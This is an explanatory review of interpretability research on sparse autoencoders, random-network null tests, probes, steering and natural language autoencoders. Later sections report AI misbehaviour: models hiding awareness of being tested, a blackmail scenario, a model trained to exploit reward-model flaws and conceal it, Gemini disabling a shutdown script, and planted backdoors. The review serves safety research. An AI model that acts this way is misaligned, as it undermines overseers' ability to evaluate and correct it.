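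Jin and colleagues instead change the objective to discourage absorption. For pairs of latents with similar directions, they square each latent's activations, add up the squares over a batch of inputs, take the square root, and penalise the sum of the two results. In the example with 100 tokens, this sum is lower for separate latents (√25 + √5, or 7.24) than with absorption (√20 + √10, or 7.63). The ordinary penalty was higher for separate latents (30) than with absorption (27.1). Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction quality. Their proof that the penalty discourages absorption relies on a condition that held for 88% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. The "consistency" here is across inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that training with two different seeds will produce the same features.

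Martin-Linares and Ling build on Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct activations by itself, so its general latents can't depend on more specific ones in the larger dictionaries. The researchers trained such an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, kept the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions, and retrained everything else. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections, and SAEs trained with them scored better on several benchmarks. But the researchers froze the encoder weights of the selected latents between rounds, so part of this consistency came from the procedure itself. The 197 latents are also only about 0.3% of a dictionary of roughly 65,000.

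## Whether standard tests can tell learned features from random ones

Agreement between autoencoders doesn't show that their latents are features of the model. Researchers also test how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations, how accurately written explanations predict when its latents activate, and how useful the latents are for detecting or changing something in the model. They often take high scores as evidence that the SAE has found real features, but the scores support that conclusion only if an SAE without real features would score clearly worse.

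### How a null test works

A null test applies a method to something that can't contain what the method is supposed to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

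*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for BERT with random weights. A simple probe, trained on the network's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews, predicted better than chance whether the sentences were positive or negative. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations depend on the words it receives, and a probe can use that.

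Researchers can test whether the learned directions matter for the score by using an SAE with random directions as a control. To test whether the model's training matters, they can use a model with random weights. They can also randomise a single block of the model or use a checkpoint from partway through training.

If a trained SAE and a random one both score 0.9, that score isn't evidence that the trained one found real features, though it may have.

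### Looking for planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial data, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so a perfect SAE could have one latent per feature. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

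| Type of SAE | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when some are much rarer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

Unlike TopK, BatchTopK chooses the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. In the second, more realistic setting, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, even though one of them had found about five times as many features as the others. Explained variance alone therefore didn't reflect this difference.

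Almost all the recovered features were common ones. The most common features were present in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. With this spread, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The TopK SAE may therefore have missed most of the features but very little of the total activity.

Explained variance may still be useful for comparing SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types on a different artificial dataset with correlated features, using two sparsity levels for each. Ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by how closely they matched the true features, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. The best SAE explained 95% of the variance and had an average similarity of 0.83 to the true features, while the worst explained 77%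 and had an average similarity of 0.31.

### Autoencoders with random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps its random starting direction, and the encoder learns when it should fire.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, and the SAE learns the latent's threshold and direction.
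- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

They compared these versions on three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, a language model described each latent, and a second copy of the model used the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. In the sparse probing test, a probe had to detect a concept, such as a profession or a language, from a single latent. In the causal editing test, they copied selected latents from one city to another. Copying from Tokyo to Paris might make the model place Paris in Japan, but the model should still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

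The handicapped SAEs did nearly as well as the trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, each of these figures comes from the best handicapped version on that test. The sparse probing figure is for the frozen decoder, and the other two are for the soft-frozen one. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma look less even:

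| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single handicapped version matches the trained SAE in every comparison. Across models and layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the 19 non-significant results are weak evidence that the handicapped versions are as good as the trained SAEs.

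The editing scores also need a different baseline, 0.5, because an edit that did nothing would get that score. Each score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, and doing nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing. In the other two layers tested, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so there was almost no editing success for the frozen versions to match.

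### How random the controls really are

The soft-frozen decoder did best on editing, but its directions are only partly random. At the limit of a cosine of 0.8, a latent's direction is

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *r* is its random starting direction and *u* is a direction at right angles to *r* that training can choose freely. Both have length 1, so *u* contributes 0.6², or 36%, of the squared length of *d*. If a true feature lies along *u*, the latent's cosine with it is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

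Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions. This rules out a close match, but a latent with a cosine of 0.6 to a feature can still be useful. They also tried stricter limits:

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Most of the squared length that training can choose | Explained variance | Causal editing |
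| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 85% | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 79% | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 73% | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 69% | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 43% | 0.56 |

Cutting the learned share from 100% to 10% lowered the editing score by 0.04, and removing the last 10% lowered it by another 0.12. So a small learned component is enough to edit facts about cities, but directions with no learned component do much worse. (The frozen decoder in the earlier table explained 57% of the variance rather than 43% because its random directions were drawn to match the spread of real activations, which gave it some information about the model.)

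A frozen decoder is a poor control for the interpretability and probing tests, because both depend on when a latent fires. The encoder determines that, and it was still trained. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

Chanin (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* as part of an audit of SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin made two damaged copies of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One kept the encoder but shuffled the directions among the latents. The other had entirely random weights, with a threshold set so that about as many latents were active as in the original.

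| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | All weights random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing on more datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Separating related concepts | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

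Shuffling did not change the results of the first three tests, which confirms that they do not depend on the directions. An SAE could pass all three even if every latent added the wrong thing to the reconstruction. The entirely random SAE scored lower than the original on every test, although on the last one the difference was only about one and a half times the spread between the original's own runs.

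Standard tests can tell a trained SAE from one with no learned parts, which answers part of the challenge from Korznikov and colleagues. But random SAEs still score surprisingly high on some of these tests. If guessing gives 0.5 on sparse probing, the random SAE closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing and the original's score. With thousands of latents to choose from, a few will track almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs themselves.

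### Why a random direction can look meaningful

Suppose each of the 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary gives a fixed random activation. The values of these activations along a single random direction form a bell curve. A latent that fires only above four standard deviations will respond to between one and two tokens on average. If one of them is "trainers", the latent's top texts would make it look like a clean detector for that word, and an explanation saying so would score well even though no network had learned anything.

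Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the statistical patterns in a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. A word that recurs in the text leaves a pattern in the activations whether or not later layers use that pattern. The authors add that their argument is not conclusive, since the two kinds of feature could still often coincide.

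Some latents in the frozen SAEs responded to more than single words. One was described as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". The SAE was reading activations from a trained model, so this latent doesn't show that such a concept exists in the text alone. If the model produces similar activations for phrases about deadlines, a partly random SAE can detect them as a group too. Separating the text's contribution from the model's requires randomising the model.

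### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

| Version | Token vectors | Other weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Untrained | Original starting values | Original starting values |
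| Fully randomised | Random | Random |
| Randomised except for token vectors | Learned | Random |
| Noise control | New random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

The two randomised versions kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In the noise control, the same word got a different vector every time, so nothing in the activations consistently corresponded to it.

A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, then used them to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were those on which the latent fired. The score is the probability that the language model ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. SAEs trained on the trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores at every layer tested, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and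 random versions.

In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues likewise found that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The gap narrowed in larger models, so the test was least informative for the models closest in size to those people use.

Random networks can give good scores because they don't destroy the structure of their input. Suppose an input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of mostly zero feature values and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

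*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed, so an SAE may recover them just as well. Real layers also have nonlinearities. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random MLPs preserve this sparse structure and sometimes increase it. They leave open whether preserving or increasing it matters more in random transformers.

The SAEs' latents did differ in kind. In a fully randomised model, one latent in layer 20 fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A latent in layer 8 of the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. To measure this difference, the researchers calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

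entropy = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token *t*. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but tended to stay lower in the random ones. Latents in the noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy isn't a good sign by itself. But only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

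The first version of the study was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The newer title identifies the measures as the problem instead, which fits the evidence better. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought they were partly due to the method for writing and scoring explanations. Kim and colleagues see a more general risk that nobody may notice language models' errors when the models both write and grade explanations.

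The result may also be specific to language, where many words are rare and meaningful by themselves. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A chess concept such as a knight fork depends on several pieces at once, so it isn't present in a single input token.

The same control would be useful for Tigges and colleagues' neuron descriptions. It would show how many neurons in an untrained model pass their test against random text. A neuron that fires on one word by accident could also pass.

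### Measures that do better

A useful measure also has to be precise enough to compare two trained SAEs. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests five times on one SAE, changing only the test's random seed. From the spread, Chanin calculated that two single scores for probing with one latent must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, the gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was only 0.03. Their SAEs and number of runs were different, but a near-tie on such a test may partly reflect noise. A larger version of the probing test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, needed a difference of only 0.004.

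Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features and checked whether the test scores ranked the SAEs correctly. Sparse probing did fairly well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 with the true quality of the directions, for concepts based on features common enough for the SAEs to learn. The test of removing a spurious correlation was much less reliable. At its usual setting, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 latents instead of 10, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Scores on that test and on the one for separating related concepts sometimes fell while an SAE was being trained on real activations.

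These two tests distinguished trained SAEs from the random one in the earlier table, but they still can't be trusted to compare trained SAEs with each other. A measure has to pass this kind of null test, but passing doesn't make it reliable. The interpretability and causal editing tests couldn't be checked on artificial data because they require real text or a real model.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied the computation between latents rather than the latents themselves. They trained one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, then measured how much each output latent changes when each input latent changes slightly. These effects form a table called a Jacobian. With 32 latents active on each side, 32 × 32, or 1,024, entries can be nonzero for each token. If each active output latent depended on only three input latents, 96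 entries would be nonzero.

The training objective penalised large entries, so it favoured pairs of SAEs with few connections between them. Farnik and colleagues applied the same penalty to trained and randomised Pythia models and found that the connections could be made much sparser in the trained ones, though they call this finding preliminary. It suggests that training produces computations in which each output depends on few inputs, and that a random network doesn't get this property merely by passing its input along. Reproducibility across SAE seeds may be informative for a similar reason, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that it fell sharply when they randomised GPT-2.

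A measure can separate trained networks from random ones without establishing that each latent is a variable the model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such controls a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. For example, the two Pythia SAEs that shared only 42% of their latents might both beat a random SAE by the same margin, and the null test would then give no reason to prefer one set of latents to the other.

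## How neuron and feature explanations perform on safety tasks

Two dictionaries can both beat a random one and still give different pictures of what a model represents, so researchers can also judge latents and neurons by whether they help with practical work. If a latent or neuron corresponds to harmful intent, it should help people detect harmful requests, change how a model responds to them, or find out why a model misbehaves. Any such result needs a comparison with the simplest method that does the same job. A latent-based detector that catches 90% of harmful requests is of little use if an ordinary probe catches 99%.

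### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs in March 2025. The team tested how well probes could detect harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2 9B, one of the company's open models. It compared an ordinary linear probe, which gives a weight to every coordinate of an activation, with probes that could use only a few SAE latents.

The researchers expected the SAE probes to perform better on unfamiliar data. A probe with thousands of weights may learn incidental patterns in its training examples, such as a common phrasing, and a probe made of a few meaningful latents should have fewer chances to do so. They tested both kinds of probe on prompts unlike the training examples, including jailbreaks, which people write to get around a model's safety training.

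The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single latent couldn't separate the training examples, but about 20 could. These also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also generalised worse when the team trained it on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations, so the reconstruction error probably contained some useful information.

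Harmful intent may be a bad fit for SAEs. It covers topics from weapons to fraud, so a dictionary could have many narrow latents for it and none for the whole category. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of concepts, using 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts. They also tested four harder conditions: few training examples, very few examples of one answer, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts. A small set of meaningful latents should help most under these conditions.

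With this many datasets, some SAE probes will score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared two toolkits, one with standard methods such as logistic regression and one with the same methods plus SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method in each toolkit that did best on validation examples and scored it on separate test examples. Adding SAE probes did not consistently improve test scores. SAEs looked promising for exposing bad labels and spurious correlations, but simple methods could do that too.

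Labelled examples give an ordinary probe a large advantage because they define exactly what it should detect, whereas an SAE learns its directions without reference to the task. Units that need no labels might still be useful when none are available, and Shone and Dunlap tested neurons in that situation. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the tokens they promote according to the J-lens.

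In open-weight models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons could therefore be a reasonable first detector for a new kind of harm, before labelled examples are available. They take less work to set up than an SAE, which has to be trained before anyone can look for a useful latent.

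### Changing what a model does

The best-known comparison of steering methods is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It used 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents for two Gemma 2 models, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. A language model rated each steered response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept (*c*), whether it followed the user's instruction (*i*) and whether it was fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

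score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

It is zero if any of the three is zero. A response rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, while one that is full of the concept but ignores the user's question scores 0. These were the average scores for four of the methods:

| Method | What it requires | Steering score (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | An instruction in words | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1 | Labelled examples and training | 0.54 |
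| Difference in means | Labelled examples | 0.24 |
| SAE latent | A trained SAE and a description | 0.17 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. If the average is (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, the steering direction is (2, 0). The same direction can also be used to detect the concept. It scored about 0.94 at detection, compared with about 0.70 for SAE latents and 0.5 for guessing.

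The SAEs scored poorly on detection partly because of the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent that best tracked each concept, detection rose to about 0.92. Steering didn't improve, so a latent that detects a concept well may still work poorly for steering the model toward it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) built on that difference in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They removed latents that had little effect on the output tokens they were supposed to promote. Steering with the remaining latents worked two to three times as well and became competitive with trained methods. AxBench's results therefore understated what latents can do, though users have to test their effects rather than rely on descriptions of what makes them fire.

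Even descriptions of a unit's output can mislead. In an experiment published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five learned units with similar descriptions. In each group, steering against only one of the units changed the model's response to a particular prompt. For the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?", three units seemed related to blue based on the tokens they promoted most, but their other properties differed, and one wasn't specific to blue.

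Shone and Dunlap selected neurons partly by what they contribute to the output, and found that the neurons' output vectors steered a model about as well as trained methods did, even though the neurons need no extra training. Prompting did better than the trained methods on AxBench, so this result doesn't make neurons the best way to steer a model.

Prompting isn't always an option, however. If researchers want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, telling it "this is not a test" might make it more suspicious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate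 rose to about 8%. SAE latents did no better than the ordinary steering vector.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Probes and steering vectors require someone to know which concept matters, and an auditor often doesn't. To study this problem, researchers train "model organisms", which are models with a planted flaw, and check whether an auditor can find the flaw.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in such a model with the same neuron in the version before finetuning. The models had three kinds of flaw:

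- A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.
- Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that results from training on a narrow set of bad examples.
- Subliminal learning is picking up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers.

Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reused functions that neurons already had. Comparing neurons helped them find the ones behind the planted behaviour and helped an auditor discover that behaviour from the weights. Natural misbehaviour could be harder to find, because narrow training on one flaw may leave clearer traces than the long and varied training of a commercial model. Success on models with planted flaws may therefore overstate how well a method works in practice.

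They also studied models that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. These models score badly on questions about cyberattacks, but the facts may be gone, or the model may have learned to give bad answers whenever the topic comes up. For most of the unlearning methods they tested, the model seemed to have learned to give bad answers, and the neurons helped to show how this suppression worked. The difference matters for safety because someone might recover hidden knowledge, and testing only the model's answers could miss it.

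### Turning activations into text and back

Latents and neurons both require an extra step in which a person or a model works out what each unit means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation *h* and writes a description *t*. The reconstructor takes only that text and produces an activation *h′*:

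*t* = verbalizer(*h*)

*h′* = reconstructor(*t*)

loss = average of |*h* − *h′*|²

As with an SAE, training aims to make *h′* as close as possible to *h*, but the reconstructor's only input is a few hundred tokens of text.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two parts could learn to pass information through text that people can't understand. In early experiments, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both parts on another Claude model's summaries of the text that led up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a good reconstruction and penalizes it for drifting too far from its earlier writing style. Explained variance rises from 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8 at the end.

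To check whether the descriptions hid information in a private code, researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the verbalizer also made false claims about the input, and these remained common throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they described broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several tokens.

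Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the message suggested it. The only obvious cue was the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when they changed it to "champagne". They then suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

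### Unspoken suspicion of a test

The most important safety result concerns whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, the model declined to do so and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions included phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

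To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the NLA's description of each. A transcript counted as "aware" if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The share of aware transcripts exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on real conversations.

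A transcript counts as aware if the grader flags any one of its 50 descriptions, so the measure is very sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate on real conversations is reassuring because, if the errors are independent, it implies that the grader wrongly flags fewer than about one in 5,000 descriptions of ordinary text. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, and both were about designing evaluations.

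Nobody can directly observe what a model "believes", so the researchers changed the circumstances in three ways and checked whether the measure moved as expected:

- They compared tests with real use, and the measure was generally higher on tests.
- They steered the model towards or away from a representation of being in a test. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose or fell accordingly.
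- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a casual message from someone in a lab. The measure stayed the same or fell on all 11, though several of the changes were within the noise.

Together these are good evidence that the measure tracks something related to testing, but they don't show how often the model suspects a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA descriptions showed suspicion in fewer transcripts than the written reasoning did, partly because they covered only 50 tokens of a response that runs to thousands. The NLA can also miss suspicion that the model states explicitly, since even tokens right next to such a statement had descriptions that didn't mention it.

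A much simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question might prompt the model to draw a conclusion it hadn't drawn before, and that a deceptive model could lie. Both are plausible reasons to prefer an NLA, but they don't show that it is more accurate. A linear probe is another alternative to an NLA and would take far less compute to run.

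### An audit with a known answer

The same researchers also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a planted goal. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score responses during training. Its training data included invented documents about 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

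The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It succeeded if it found the common cause of the odd behaviours, which was the target's knowledge that they exploit reward models. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools. SAE latents pointed to individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not to their common cause.

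The improvement is large in relative terms, but the NLA-equipped agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. Three features of the design made the task easier for them:

- The researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already located a representation of reward-model flaws. An NLA for a later layer named specific flaws but never produced terms for the common cause. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
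- The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had learned from the same invented documents. Auditors could do the same with any model whose weights they have, but it makes it hard to tell how much of a description comes from the activation and how much from the verbalizer's own knowledge.
- The researchers extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old one undervalued it.

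Searching the pretraining data, the simplest method, worked best when the agents could do it. They searched for "reward model" or something similar, found the invented documents almost immediately, and gained nothing from the NLA. NLAs are therefore most useful when no such documents exist or the auditor can't search them.

A probe computes one dot product per activation, while an NLA generates about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use an NLA to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They also tried using NLAs as a starting point for models that answer specific questions about an activation. A simpler method, which trains a model to reproduce the text before the activation, was often just as good and took less compute to train.

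### What a good reconstruction can't establish

A description affects the training loss only through the activation *h′* that the reconstructor produces from it. Two descriptions that produce the same *h′* get the same score, even if one is true and the other false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to *identify* an activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does.

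In their invented example, a description links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news wouldn't change the score, nor would replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. In practice, different wording would usually shift the reconstruction a little, but the score would depend on the size and direction of that shift, not on whether the claim is true.

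Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the truth of a description matters. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that removing false but related claims also did more harm than removing unrelated ones, as one would expect if only closeness to the right activation mattered. The experiment used only claims about the input text, so it didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

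The criticism is most serious for the findings about tests. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but it might represent the artificial style of the prompts or the formatting of benchmarks instead of a belief about being in a test. If so, more realistic prompts would also lower the measure. The steering experiment is harder to explain this way, because its vectors came from comparing a prompt that stated the model was undergoing testing with a matched control. So the NLA can probably detect a representation of testing specifically, but the experiment doesn't show what that representation does when nobody is steering. In Sonnet 4.5, subtracting such a representation brought out misaligned actions, which suggests that it can affect behaviour, though that was a different model.

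NLAs allow direct tests of causal claims. Researchers can edit a description, reconstruct activations from both versions, and steer the model along the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a prompt that asked for a random odd number but included a hidden instruction saying that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, steering with the resulting vector produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector. The edit didn't mention any particular answer, so it probably changed something the model used in choosing one.

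Šekrst and Geld agree that this shows a causal connection, but they note that a representation of the task's instructions would respond to the edit in the same way as a "belief" about rewards. The original behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface. In another experiment, steering by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

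Researchers disagree less about how to use NLAs than the criticism might suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already recommend checking descriptions by other methods, and did so in their case studies. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest for hidden goals and deception, where people need them most. They propose separating claims that identify a state from claims about what it does, and marking the latter as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. They also want researchers to report how often an NLA's checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of its error rate on the rest. Each check would add work, but the edit-and-steer method could automate part of it.

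### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave its broader reasons for moving away from SAEs. It had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing a concrete safety problem and using whatever method solves it. Nanda and colleagues write that their 2024 work on SAEs had focused on reducing reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. They reduced the error without learning how low it needed to be, or what an SAE that reached that level could do.

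The team now recommends "proxy tasks", which give measurable feedback and stand in for a larger goal. One was probing for harmful intent, from which they learned more than they had from reconstruction scores. Results on removing knowledge from models were similarly poor. The team also recommends trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and guessed that the instructions confused it, because it couldn't both finish its task and allow the shutdown. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

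Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs a powerful tool for finding things that nobody was looking for. They give three examples: representations of whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, a hidden goal, and planning that the output doesn't reveal. Researchers who already know what they want to study usually do better to build a labelled dataset. The team objected that SAEs were getting more of the field's effort than their usefulness seemed to justify.

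Some readers objected that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, with practical uses nobody could have predicted. The team accepts that this may be true and is divided about how much undirected research the field needs. But it expects such research to attract too many people anyway, because researchers enjoy it. The evidence from SAEs doesn't settle this disagreement. A few years of disappointing results on practical tasks are a good reason to stop recommending SAEs for those tasks, but weaker evidence about what a better decomposition might eventually achieve.

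Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team was now concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

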